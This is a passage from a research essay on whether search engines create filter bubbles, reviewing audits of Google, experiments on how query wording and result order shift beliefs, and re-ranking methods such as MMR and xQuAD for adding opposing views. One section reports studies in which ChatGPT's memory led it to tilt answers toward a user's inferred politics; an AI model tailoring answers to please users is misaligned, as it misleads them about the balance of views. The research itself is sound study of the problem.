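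Genot, Jiborn and colleagues (2020) drew a testable prediction from the filter bubble hypothesis in *In Search of the Climate Change Filter Bubble*: people who firmly believe a claim should get a larger share of top results supporting it than people who firmly reject it. A proper test needs identical queries, users with opposed views and someone to read the pages. The large studies all lack at least one of these.

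### What people saw, clicked and read

The best evidence about real searches is *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of a 2023 *Nature* article. (Its lead author is Ronald Robertson, not the Robertson who examined the probability ranking principle in 1977.) During the 2018 and 2020 US election cycles, volunteers answered a survey about their politics and installed a browser extension that saved their Google results. The researchers also recorded which pages the volunteers opened straight after a search and what else they visited on the web. According to *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (Stening, 2023), the published samples totalled 102,114 results pages from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020.

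Each news site had a score based on who shared it on Twitter, on a scale from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). The *New York Times* scored −0.26 and Fox News 0.61. The researchers averaged the scores of the sites each person encountered, then compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats.

| News sites compared | Partisan gap, 2018 | Partisan gap, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites on people's Google results pages | 0.062 | 0.037 |
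| Sites people opened from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

These gaps are from the preprint, which had 459 participants in 2020 rather than 418. The published article reports the same pattern, though its figures may differ slightly.

In 2020, the Google results shown to a typical strong Republican and a typical strong Democrat were only slightly further apart in partisan lean than the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The news they read overall was as far apart as Fox News and Breitbart, which is well to the right of Fox. Robertson and colleagues concluded that people reach partisan news more through their own choices than through Google's algorithm.

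The participants typed their own queries, so personalisation, location and wording could all have made the two parties' results differ. Together they made very little difference. Strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news than independents in 2020, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the text of the queries.

The averages include any search that returned a news site, so a large gap on abortion might not show up among thousands of searches about football and celebrities. The volunteers had also agreed to let researchers monitor them, and the data came only from desktop computers.

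The case for "users' own choices" is weaker than the bottom row of the table suggests. People often reach news through Facebook or Twitter, whose algorithms choose what they see and may account for some of that gap. Clicks on Google's results are better evidence of choice. After accounting for queries, strong Republicans opened more right-leaning sites than independents did, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats showed no reliable difference from independents, so choosing agreeable results from Google's list was not a general habit of partisans in this sample.

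### The same queries from 150 invented users

Because the volunteers searched for different things, the effect of personalisation can't be isolated from their records. Matter, Hodler and Ladwig (2022), in *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*, kept the queries the same and varied the users. They built 150 automated users, put six in each of 25 American cities and ran them from October 2020 to February 2021. A third visited liberal sites and searched for liberal phrases, a third did the same with conservative ones, and the rest did neither. Every day, all 150 entered the same election-related queries, such as "illegal ballots".

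The first part of Pariser's claim, that Google personalises results, held up. Two users who entered the same query on the same day shared, on average, about six results out of eight. Google also gave more places to sites that a user had visited before, even though none of the users had logged in. The second part, that personalisation favours a user's political views, mostly failed. Users with conservative habits didn't get more conservative results than users with liberal habits. The familiar sites that gained places were mainly popular and fairly centrist, and most of the partisan sites were too obscure to reach the first page, however often a user had visited them.

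Location affected search results more than browsing habits did. Users in Democratic cities got more liberal results than users in Republican cities, mainly because Google favoured local news sites. *Web Search Personalization during the US 2020 Election* (Matter and Hodler, 2025) reports strong evidence of ideological segregation between places, but limited evidence of segregation by browsing habits within a place.

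A liberal in a liberal city therefore gets roughly what Pariser feared, results that lean towards her own views, even if Google has no information about her politics. If she lived in a conservative city, her results would lean towards her neighbours' views instead. The first situation is more common, because liberals outnumber conservatives in liberal cities.

### Results that volunteers sent in

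Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2019), in *What did you see?*, collected results for the same searches from more than 4,000 ordinary people during the 2017 German election. Fewer than two results in ten differed on average when people searched for politicians, and at most four did when they searched for parties. These figures are upper limits on personalisation, because results can also differ for other reasons, such as breaking news.

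*Assessing Recommendation Diversity in Search Results* (Bruns, Angus and colleagues, 2025) found personalisation in only a few situations, such as when a search for "vaccine" brought up nearby vaccination centres. The study recruited nearly 1,000 people in Australia, whose browsers automatically sent preset queries to Google and YouTube in 2021 and 2022. It scored the similarity of two people's lists of results from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same results in the same order). In October 2021, the average for "Scott Morrison", then the prime minister, was 0.91.

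Nechushtai, Zamith and Lewis (2023), in *More of the Same?*, had 1,598 Americans search five platforms in May 2019 and report the top three links. The participants were signed in to their accounts, which should have given the platforms more data for personalising results, but liberals, moderates and conservatives mostly got the same leading sources. When they searched Google News for "immigration", for example, 94% of the liberals and 85% of the conservatives got a link to the *New York Times*. However, the researchers called results highly homogeneous if three of the four most common sources were the same in every group, a coarse measure that could miss differences in order or further down the page.

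All three audits used short, general queries, such as a politician's name or the word "crime". Bruns and colleagues avoided topics such as COVID-19 conspiracies because the searches would have ended up in the volunteers' own search histories. A name has some obvious best results, including an encyclopedia article and the person's own website, so there is little room to tailor the list. But hundreds of pages fit a query like "should voting be compulsory" about equally well, so even a slight adjustment for the user could change which ones reach the top.

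### A small test that read the pages

Genot and colleagues recruited climate activists, climate sceptics and a control group in Sweden, and asked them all to enter the same eight search queries, including "global warming" and "manmade climate change". Someone who didn't know the purpose of the study then labelled each page in the results as supporting the view that humans are causing climate change, disputing it or neutral.

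The lists varied considerably, but not according to users' opinions. Everyone got mostly supportive or neutral pages, and sceptics had slightly fewer sceptical links on their first pages of results than activists did. For all three groups, the first sceptical link on a first page appeared in about fourth place on average.

This is the right way to test Pariser's claim, but only 16 people returned usable results, and three of them were sceptics. In a second attempt, the researchers got back six of the flash drives they had sent out. They called the pilot inconclusive, though they thought it would have picked up a very strong effect. The participants were also logged out of Google, which may have reduced any personalisation.

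### Bruns's case against the concept

Axel Bruns, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the idea of a filter bubble has done more harm than good. He complains that Pariser never defined it clearly, so researchers have had to invent their own definitions. As a result, a study that finds bubbles may not contradict one that doesn't. He also argues that people who use search engines and social media seem to get more varied news than people who don't, and that the idea's popularity has distracted researchers from more important problems.

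The complaint about definitions is fair to Pariser, but the question can still be studied, since Genot and colleagues wrote a version that could be tested. Bruns proposes that a filter bubble forms when a group of people choose to communicate mainly with each other. This definition may suit social media, but it leaves out the algorithm, which was the point of Pariser's claim about search.

By 2025, Bruns and colleagues were describing the idea that search engines put people in individual bubbles as "thoroughly disproven". The evidence comes fairly close to justifying that for general political queries on Google, but not for contested questions, which the audits hardly covered. Google's results do, however, vary with the politics of the user's city.

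### What a shared list can leave out

David Lazer, one of Robertson's co-authors, told Stening that Google could prioritise the news sites people already visit but doesn't. "They tend to show diverse content, diverse choices," he said. The small partisan gaps are much better evidence that Google doesn't favour those sites than that its results are diverse. If Google gave every American the same ten essays in favour of compulsory voting, the partisan gap would be zero, but nobody would see the case against it.

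Scores for news sites can't reveal this problem. If five of those essays came from sites scoring −0.3 and five from sites scoring 0.3, the list would average zero and look politically balanced. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses differences within a site. For example, a newspaper that publishes columns on both sides of a question gets one score for all of them. The studies that labelled stances on a question often found lists leaning one way, and the lean didn't depend on who was searching.

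A slant that everyone shares is in one respect worse than a personal one. Two neighbours in different filter bubbles might fill the gaps in each other's reading by talking, but if both have read the same ten essays, neither can supply what is missing. Nechushtai and colleagues have a related worry that a few national outlets crowd out local ones. Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for Elected Officials*, found a similar concentration when they searched for members of the US House of Representatives from every congressional district. Seven websites, including Wikipedia and Twitter, supplied 64% of the results. A shared list is good when it is right, and factual questions such as where Barack Obama was born don't need personalised answers.

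### Are the words people type a choice?

The narrow search effect depends on both the user and the algorithm, since the user picks the words and the ranking matches them. Saying that users' choices matter more than the algorithm obscures this by implying that only one is responsible. When Robertson and colleagues accounted for the text of people's queries, they removed the influence of wording from their comparison, but they didn't show that this influence was harmless.

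Their figures also can't show how large the effect of phrasing is, because the analysis of query text picks up what people search for as well as how they phrase it. A Republican who looks up border security more often than a Democrat does will see different sites, even if both phrase their queries the same way. The audits with preset queries can't measure the effect either, because everyone in them sent the same queries.

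There is some evidence that the wording of searches follows politics. In an appendix to their article, Matter and Hodler (2024) took phrases typical of either Democrats or Republicans in Congress and checked how often people in each state typed them into Google. States that voted more Republican in 2020 tended to search with more Republican phrases, with a moderate correlation of 0.49. This result compares states, so it doesn't show how individuals search. Bruns and colleagues have begun a second phase of their project to study wording directly, using automated users and queries that range from "are vaccines harmful?" to "how often should I get vaccinated?"

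These findings strengthen the case for letting users decide how wide a range of views they see. Google doesn't seem to sort people by their politics, and someone who picks the pages they agree with from a mixed list is making the kind of choice Grimmelmann wants to protect. Supporters of a duty to show opposing views can no longer rely much on Pariser's argument that personalisation slants results without users knowing, at least for ordinary web search. But they can still point to results that leave out the same things for everyone, and to people who haven't really chosen to see one side because they don't know that the phrasing of their question affects what they get.

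### Assistants that remember their users

An AI assistant with a memory can have much more direct information about a user's politics than a search engine, which has to infer them from clicks. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether this information affects the assistant's answers. Without naming a party, they gave ChatGPT typical Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, either through its memory or its custom instructions, a settings page where users describe themselves. They then asked it eight questions on other subjects in new chats.

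The answers shifted towards the politics that ChatGPT had apparently inferred. Answers for the Republican user mentioned the economy and local matters more often, while those for the Democratic user had more about democracy and global matters. The answers for a user with no stated opinions were closest to those for the Democratic user with custom instructions. The study used only eight questions, too few to reliably estimate the size of the shift, since ChatGPT's answers vary at random. It also tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

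Repeating each statement up to ten times did not get ChatGPT to save the opinions to its memory, so the researchers discussed the subjects with it instead. After eight messages about abortion, it saved a note beginning "Strongly supports abortion rights". A user who talks politics with an assistant could therefore create a political profile without meaning to, although ChatGPT lets people read and delete what it has saved.

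Training on users' reactions could strengthen this kind of tailoring. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), researchers trained small language models on feedback from users with different politics, then told them whether the next user was a Democrat or a Republican. One model, Mistral-7B, changed its answer on about 19–24% of the test questions, with a modest shift towards the user's party. Another, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did so on only 3–4%, with almost no political shift. Such training can therefore produce personalisation but doesn't always do so, and results from two small models are weak evidence about the much larger ones that most people use.

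Memory may also affect how people regard an assistant. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which giving a chatbot access to earlier chats made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool. People who see a chatbot as a friend might be less inclined to ask what it has left out.

Tests on a new account with no history will miss all of this. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), researchers had people paste the same 13 questions into their own ChatGPT accounts, much as the volunteers in Germany and Australia ran preset searches. An audit of contested questions could use the same method and should record the pages the assistant fetches as well as its answers. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu compared only the answers, so their study can't show whether a remembered opinion changes what an assistant looks up or only how it words its answer.

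## Whether one-sided results change beliefs, and whether broader results help

A one-sided list of search results does little harm if readers discount it. Someone who reads ten essays in favour of compulsory voting might remember that there is another side, or might hold a view too firm for any essay to change. Researchers have tested how often this happens by controlling what people see when they search and then asking them what they believe.

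### How beliefs get into queries

Eugina Leung of Tulane University and Urminsky ran the main experiments on the narrow search effect. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (2025) describes 21 of their studies, with 9,906 participants. They registered their plans for 14 of the studies in advance, which left them less room to pick out convenient results afterwards.

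In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and wrote Google queries to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis then rated which way each query leaned. Between 9% and 34% of the queries on each topic leaned one way, and the lean tended to match the writer's beliefs. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In another study, 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34.

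These relationships are fairly weak. Even a correlation of 0.34 means that beliefs account for only about 12% of the variation in how queries leaned. People rarely slanted their queries on purpose. Only 8% of those who chose their own food or drink said they were looking for confirmation, and leaving them out hardly changed the correlation.

The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. Of 73 popular Google queries about caffeine, 26% leaned one way. Between the 2020 election and Biden's inauguration, the more Republican a state was, the more its people tended to search for "Trump win" or "Trump won" rather than the same phrases about Biden, with a correlation of 0.53. Like Matter and Hodler's figure for partisan phrases, this correlation compares states, not individuals.

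### What one-sided results do to opinions

To test whether the wording of a search affects beliefs, Leung and Urminsky ran six studies with 1,658 people. They randomly assigned each person to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have started with similar beliefs on average.

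After searching, the two groups' beliefs differed on all six topics. The gap was smallest for crime rates, at 0.29 standard deviations, and largest for nuclear energy, at 1.39. If opinions follow a bell curve, this means the average person who searched for "nuclear energy is good" ended up more favourable than about 92% of those who searched for the opposite. On caffeine, people who looked up its benefits averaged 5.06 on a seven-point scale, and people who looked up its risks averaged 3.51. Those who searched for both averaged 4.43.

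Leung and Urminsky tested whether the search phrases themselves had influenced people's beliefs by showing 251 people identical results about caffeine while telling them that the results came from different queries. Their beliefs didn't differ, so the pages had changed people's beliefs in the main experiments. ChatGPT's answers also made opinions diverge, even though they acknowledged the other side, but that study used GPT-3.5, now a very old model.

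One experiment tested whether one-sided results affect what people do. Leung and Urminsky had 346 Dutch undergraduates search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then let them choose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks. Choosing a free drink is a minor decision, but it is stronger evidence than a rating on a scale.

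In those experiments, everyone used an assigned phrase. The effect is much smaller when people write their own queries, many of which are neutral. In another study, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine and wrote a query. Some then searched with their own query and others with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of initial belief was associated with an extra 0.64 points of final belief among people who used their own query, and 0.55 among those who used the broad one. The direction of people's own queries explained only about 7% of the link between their earlier and later beliefs. Whichever query they used, most people who viewed caffeine favourably before searching still did afterwards.

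### What helped, and what didn't

Leaving users to find a range of views themselves would work better if they corrected their own narrow searches. Leung and Urminsky asked half of a group of 130 people to search a second time, and that half's final beliefs followed their initial ones at least as closely as after a single search. The group was small, but the second search showed no sign of helping.

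The researchers had more success with a prompt, which asked 431 people how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite query. When the question came after the search and the ratings, too late to affect them, the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups was 1.67 points. When it came before the search, the gap was 0.87. Leung and Urminsky emphasise that the prompt didn't remove the effect, but one question cut it almost in half, which is a better result for user education than Urminsky's own remarks suggest. However, nobody asks people this question when they search at home.

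The researchers then built their own search engine so they could change the results without changing the query. In one version, 333 people typed any query they liked about caffeine and received results for that query, for caffeine's benefits, for its risks, or for both. The beliefs of people who saw both ended up between those of the "benefits" and "risks" groups. Another version alternated results for the user's query with results for a broad one, which also shifted beliefs.

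The experiment closest to party politics asked 770 people about how thinking abilities change with age. Leung and Urminsky ran it while critics were questioning President Biden's age, but didn't mention him, to avoid provoking partisan reactions. People who saw a broad set of results had a more positive view of ageing than people who saw results for their own queries (3.88 versus 3.28).

Users didn't rate the broader results as less useful or less relevant in any of these studies. This is some evidence against Goldman's prediction that people would see pages forced into the results as irrelevant. The evidence is limited because participants used the engine only once, for an assigned topic, and someone who searches every day might become impatient. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button, though people who express interest may not use it.

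It is also unclear whether the broader results made anyone's beliefs more accurate. People tended to think better of caffeine after seeing results for the broad query than after seeing results for their own queries. Someone who wants search engines to follow the evidence would need to know whether the more favourable view was more accurate, but that depends on what caffeine does to the body, which the experiments weren't designed to determine.

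Leung and Urminsky say that broader results should help when people's beliefs affect their queries, the queries affect the results, and the beliefs are open to change. They concentrated on caffeine partly because people's opinions about it are easy to change. When Leung described the benefits to Scientific American for *How You Search the Internet Can Reinforce Your Beliefs*, she added, "At least for the topics we tested." The largest gap was on nuclear energy, a real policy dispute, so the effect of one-sided results isn't confined to trivial subjects. But the researchers tested broader results only on caffeine and ageing. On compulsory voting, broader results may have a similar effect on an American who has never thought about it, but quite a different one on an Australian who has been voting under it for decades.

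### Elections on an invented search engine

The best-known experiments on search and voting appear in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), by the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, who later led the study of volunteers' Google results. The five experiments involved 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Epstein and Robertson built an imitation of Google called Kadoodle and filled it with 30 real results about an election, six to a page.

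Most of the American participants knew little or nothing about the 2010 Australian election. They read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, said whom they would vote for, spent up to 15 minutes searching, and then answered again. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. In some experiments, the researchers disguised the slant by moving a page favouring the other candidate into third or fourth place.

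Epstein and Robertson measured the effect as the percentage increase in the number of people who said they would vote for the favoured candidate. This figure is easy to misread, so the table also gives the candidate's share of the vote in the groups that saw slanted results, calculated from the vote counts in the paper.

| Experiment | Support for the favoured candidate before | After | Reported increase |
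|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 46% | 68% | 48.4% |
| San Diego, opposing page in fourth place | 44% | 72% | 63.3% |
| San Diego, opposing page in third place | 44% | 60% | 36.7% |
| United States, online | 50% | 69% | 37.1% |
| India, during the 2014 election | 34% | 37% | 10.6% |

*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, overstates the 2015 experiments when it describes them as shifting the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". In the large American experiment, an increase of 37.1% meant the favoured candidate gained about 19 voters in every 100.

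The Indian experiment is the most realistic of the five, because its 2,150 participants were undecided voters in an election still under way. They already knew a lot about the candidates, and the net gain was fewer than four voters in every 100. In the online American experiment, the effect was also smaller, by roughly half, among the few people who were familiar with the Australian candidates.

Even a small effect could decide a close election. To estimate the largest winning margin a slanted ranking could overturn, Epstein and Robertson multiplied the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided and the percentage increase. If 80% are online, 10% of them are undecided and the increase is 25%, the margin is 2% of the vote. With the 10.6% increase found in India, it falls to about 0.8%. Both figures assume that every undecided voter with internet access uses the slanted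 search engine.

The experiments show what an extreme ranking could do, but they don't show that Google produces one. Nearly every result on their first pages favoured the same candidate, whereas in Gezici and colleagues' audit of Google and Bing, one side typically led by two or three articles in ten. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that the effect of a single search may fade within hours, though they expected repeated exposure to strengthen it. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, published in 2025, reports that seeing similarly biased content several times produces larger shifts in opinions and voting preferences.

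Epstein and Robertson also reported that people who noticed the slant moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. Later papers repeat this claim, but the evidence for it is thin. In the American experiment, support for the candidate rose by 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed and by 36.3% among everyone else, but the first figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 32% to 58%, a range that includes the second. In the Indian experiment, only ten people noticed the slant.

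The basic effect has replicated better. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with the 2015 British election and found an increase of 39.0%. Warnings about the slant reduced the effect, but only alternating the two candidates' pages eliminated it.

### Order or composition?

Everyone in Epstein and Robertson's experiments could open the same 30 web pages, but people spent most of their time on the first page of results, which was almost entirely on one side. The ranking may have changed their minds because they gave extra weight to whatever ranked highest, or simply because they read more pages in favour of one candidate.

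In his Senate testimony, *America's Digital Shield* (2023), Epstein argues that everyday searches train people to trust the top result. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is nearly always at the top, so people bring the same trust to questions that have no single right answer. His team found some support for this. When they put the answers to simple questions in random positions, slanted political results had less influence afterwards.

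Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to separate the two explanations in a preregistered study. They gave 364 people with mild opinions a single page of ten search results, five supporting and five opposing, on a question such as whether zoos should exist. The order of the results ranged from most slanted, with all five from one side first, to least slanted, with the two sides mixed.

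Most people changed their opinions after searching, by about one point on a seven-point scale on average. The order of the results did not significantly affect the size of the change, and in a further analysis, the data were about 8.5 times more likely if order had no effect than if it had one.

This test had a weakness, because it measured how far people's opinions moved but not in which direction. Suppose a woman with no opinion on zoos would move one point against them after reading a mixed list, but one point in favour after reading a list with the supporting pages first. The order would have changed her conclusion, but her change would count as one point in both cases. Draws and colleagues had planned to use the direction as well, but dropped it because half of the slanted lists favoured each side, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

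There were signs of an effect on the direction in which people's views moved. With the most slanted order, people who saw the supporting pages first moved 0.50 points towards support, and people who saw the opposing pages first moved 0.17 points against. Supportive pages made up 74% of those the first group opened, compared with 32% for the second group. Across the whole study, people tended to move towards whichever side they had read more of, with a correlation of 0.34. Among the 77 people who read equal numbers of pages from each side, it made no difference which side came first.

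Draws and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, and more than half of their participants answered the same question, whether obesity is a disease. Still, the findings are consistent with each other. The order of results seems to affect what people think mainly by affecting what they read. This would also explain Epstein and Robertson's results, since a reader who stopped after the first page had read almost nothing from the other side.

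If that is right, an operator can't judge a list only by how many results take each side. When a page shows five essays in favour of compulsory voting followed by five against, most readers will open two or three near the top. In the zoo experiment, about 55% of people opened the first result and only about 15% opened the sixth, even though they had to spend at least two minutes on the page. An opposing essay in tenth place would do very little, and moving it to second would probably do more good than adding three others at the bottom.

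### Do opposing views backfire?

Mill expected open debate to harden committed partisans, and a well-known experiment seemed to confirm this. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered some participants $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side.

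Republicans who received the offer became more conservative, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The estimated change was 0.60 points among those who could answer every question about the messages, but only 53 people could. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, a change small enough to be due to chance. Bail and colleagues couldn't tell what caused the Republicans' reaction. They suggested it might have been hostility to elites, since the messages came from prominent people, or a month of extra exposure to politics.

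Later research suggests that backfire is the exception. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment during the 2020 US election that reduced how much content 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They saw more from sources on the other side, but none of the eight attitudes measured, including political extremity and dislike of the other party, changed detectably. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side Shows Scarce Boomerang Effects* also found little backfire. According to *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy*, people who saw news from opposing outlets on Facebook for two months came to dislike the other side less.

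The kind of message may explain some of the difference, since a stream of remarks from opposing politicians is more irritating than a news report. Search results differ even more from the messages in Bail's experiment, because the user has asked about the subject. A single opposing essay seems unlikely to provoke the reaction that Bail and colleagues got from hundreds of partisan messages, but none of these social media experiments tested that directly.

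The Facebook result is a problem for both critics and supporters of a duty to show opposing views. If seeing more of the other side changes almost nothing among people with settled politics, then adding opposing search results probably won't reduce polarisation much, and Sunstein's case for the duty rests partly on the hope that it will. The result weakens Mill's case less, because he wanted people to know the other side's reasons whether or not they changed their minds, and a survey of political attitudes doesn't measure that knowledge.

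### When searching makes a false story more believable

Searching online about a false news story can make people more likely to believe it, although teachers and social media companies often advise people to look up suspicious stories. In the first of five experiments in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), 3,006 Americans judged popular news articles within two days of publication, and the researchers encouraged half of them to search online first. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. Searching made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

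In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called an article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. The effect was about as large months after publication, after fact-checkers had time to respond, and for stories about COVID-19, which reliable outlets were covering heavily.

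In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 percentage points overall, but the increase appeared only among people whose results included sites with poor reliability ratings. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. This comparison can't prove that the unreliable sites caused the increase, because people who got better results may have been better at judging news anyway.

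The wording of the query also mattered. About 9% of queries were simply the article's headline or web address. When people searched for a false article this way, 77% of their queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Reliable outlets don't use that phrase, so searching for it leads to what researchers call a data void, a topic or phrase for which a search engine has few credible pages. Of the queries that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the queries that mentioned famine without "engineered" did.

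This is close to the narrow search effect, except that the slanted words came from the article, not the reader's own beliefs. A sceptic who copied the headline to check it could get the same poor results as a believer.

Searching can also help. It made people more likely to believe true articles, by 15 percentage points in the fifth experiment, although the gain was inconsistent for articles from mainstream outlets, which people may have trusted already. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* describes a study in which 104 people watched misleading videos and found them less credible after searching online. The study was much smaller than any of Aslett's experiments, but it suggests that the effect of searching depends on what information is available.

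Broader results could help with false stories if the engine broadened the query in the right way. An engine that mixed in results for "famine" would have given readers of the "engineered famine" article some reliable reporting. Leung and Urminsky's engine did something similar when it mixed results for a broad caffeine query with results for the user's own query. But a rule that simply required pages on both sides could spread false stories. Leung and Urminsky give the example of Obama's birthplace, where broader results would dilute the misinformation for people who had searched for it but would also introduce it to people who hadn't.

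## How opposing views can be added to a ranking, and what it costs in relevance

To bring opposing views near the top, a search engine can rank pages by relevance as usual and then reorder the best twenty, fifty or hundred by a second rule, a step called re-ranking. If the rule rewards variety in general, the top results may still come from only one side. Reserving places for each side avoids this, but only if software can tell which side a page takes.

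Every rule that adds opposing views lowers the measured relevance of the top results somewhat, because the highest-scoring pages were already there. Users may not notice, since participants in Leung and Urminsky's experiments didn't rate broader results as less relevant.

### Penalising pages that resemble each other

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) is one of the oldest re-ranking rules and still one of the easiest to use. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) proposed it in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* to avoid repetition in a list. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) reports that two popular toolkits for retrieval-augmented generation let developers switch MMR on with a single setting, but without guidance on when to use it.

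MMR builds the list one page at a time. It takes the most relevant page first, then scores each remaining page like this:

MMR score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest page already chosen

The weight λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the formula gives ordinary relevance ranking, and at 0 it ranks pages only by how much they differ from those already on the list. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested that searchers start at about 0.3 to survey a subject, then rephrase the query and move to about 0.7 to concentrate on the important parts. They tried the method with five undergraduates, and four chose it over ordinary ranking for a search task.

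Software usually measures how similar two pages are by converting each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and comparing the lists. Pages on the same topic tend to have similar embeddings even when they reach opposite conclusions.

Suppose an engine has already chosen A1, an essay in favour of compulsory voting with a relevance of 0.90. The candidates for second place are A2, also in favour, and B1, which is against. A2 compares voting to jury service, which A1 never mentions, so its similarity to A1 is only 0.50. B1 answers A1 point by point and has a similarity of 0.80. With λ at 0.5, the scores are:

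- A2 (for, relevance 0.88): 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.19
- B1 (against, relevance 0.86): 0.5 × 0.86 − 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.03

MMR therefore adds a second essay in favour. Adjusting λ wouldn't change this, because A2 is both more relevant than B1 and less similar to A1. A good reply to an argument has to discuss the same things as the argument, and MMR penalises that similarity.

Brouillette and colleagues found an extreme case in ArguAna, a test collection where the task is to find the best counterargument to a given argument. On a measure that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top, ordinary ranking scored 38.3 out of 100 and MMR with λ at 0.5 scored 0.2. The right counterargument has an embedding very close to the query's, so a rule that favours more distant documents discards it. They ran this test only once, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

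### Rewarding stances that the list doesn't cover yet

In *Exploiting Query Reformulations for Web Search Result Diversification*, Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2010) presented a different method, xQuAD (short for "explicit query aspect diversification"). It starts from a list of things a user might want and checks how well the chosen pages cover each one. They designed it for queries like "java", which could refer to a programming language, a coffee or an island, and took the possible meanings from related searches that commercial engines suggest. On a controversial topic, the list can consist of stances instead.

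The score has a part for relevance and a part for coverage:

xQuAD score = (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × the sum, over all stances, of (weight of the stance × how well the page covers it × how much of it is still uncovered)

Here λ is the weight on coverage, whereas in MMR it is the weight on relevance. To find how much of a stance is still uncovered, the method multiplies together (1 − coverage) for every page already chosen. If A1 covers the case in favour at 0.90, 0.10 of that case remains uncovered, as does the whole case against.

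Suppose that each stance has a weight of 0.5, that a page's relevance also measures how well it covers its own stance, and that it doesn't cover the other stance at all. With λ at 0.5 again:

- A2: 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.88 × 0.10) = 0.462
- B1: 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.86 × 1) = 0.645

B1 now wins easily, and its resemblance to A1 makes no difference. Choosing it lowers relevance by 0.02. A λ of 0.05 would be just enough to put B1 ahead. The stances needn't have equal weights. Santos and colleagues suggest that a weight could reflect the share of users interested in each aspect. With 0.7 for the case in favour and 0.3 for the case against, B1 would still win by 0.559 to 0.471.

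But xQuAD doesn't produce equal shares, even with equal weights. Once A1 and B1 are both on the list, little of either stance is left to cover, and the order depends almost entirely on relevance again. A2 comes third. For fourth place, another essay in favour, with a relevance of 0.87, scores 0.438, while a second opposing essay, with a relevance of 0.80, scores 0.428. If the web has plenty of good essays in favour, the top ten could contain nine of them and only B1 against.

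This happens partly because the example treats a relevance of 0.86 as if one essay made 86% of the case against compulsory voting, which is a very generous estimate. Lower coverage figures would keep boosting the side with fewer pages further down the ranking. An operator has to choose these figures, and the choice affects the mix of views as much as λ does.

Draws and colleagues tried xQuAD on the search results they had audited. The average bias of the top ten fell from 0.47 to 0.42 when pages were labelled only as for, against or neutral, and to 0.39 when the labels covered all seven strengths of opinion. A version that also spread out the types of reason given on each side reduced it to 0.35. When this version was applied to every page collected on the topic, and not only the 50 results for one query, the bias fell to 0.29. Some of the original bias therefore came from which pages the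 query had retrieved, and reordering those pages could not have removed it.

The improvement is real but smaller than one might expect, given that the method used experts' labels, which a search engine would have to generate with software. The bias score also ignores how relevant each page is, so the study can't show how much the extra variety reduced relevance.

### Reserving places for each side

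A stance quota is easier to explain to users than either formula. The operator fixes how many places each stance gets and fills them with the most relevant pages available. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, use a quota of this kind to choose the five documents that a language model reads before it answers:

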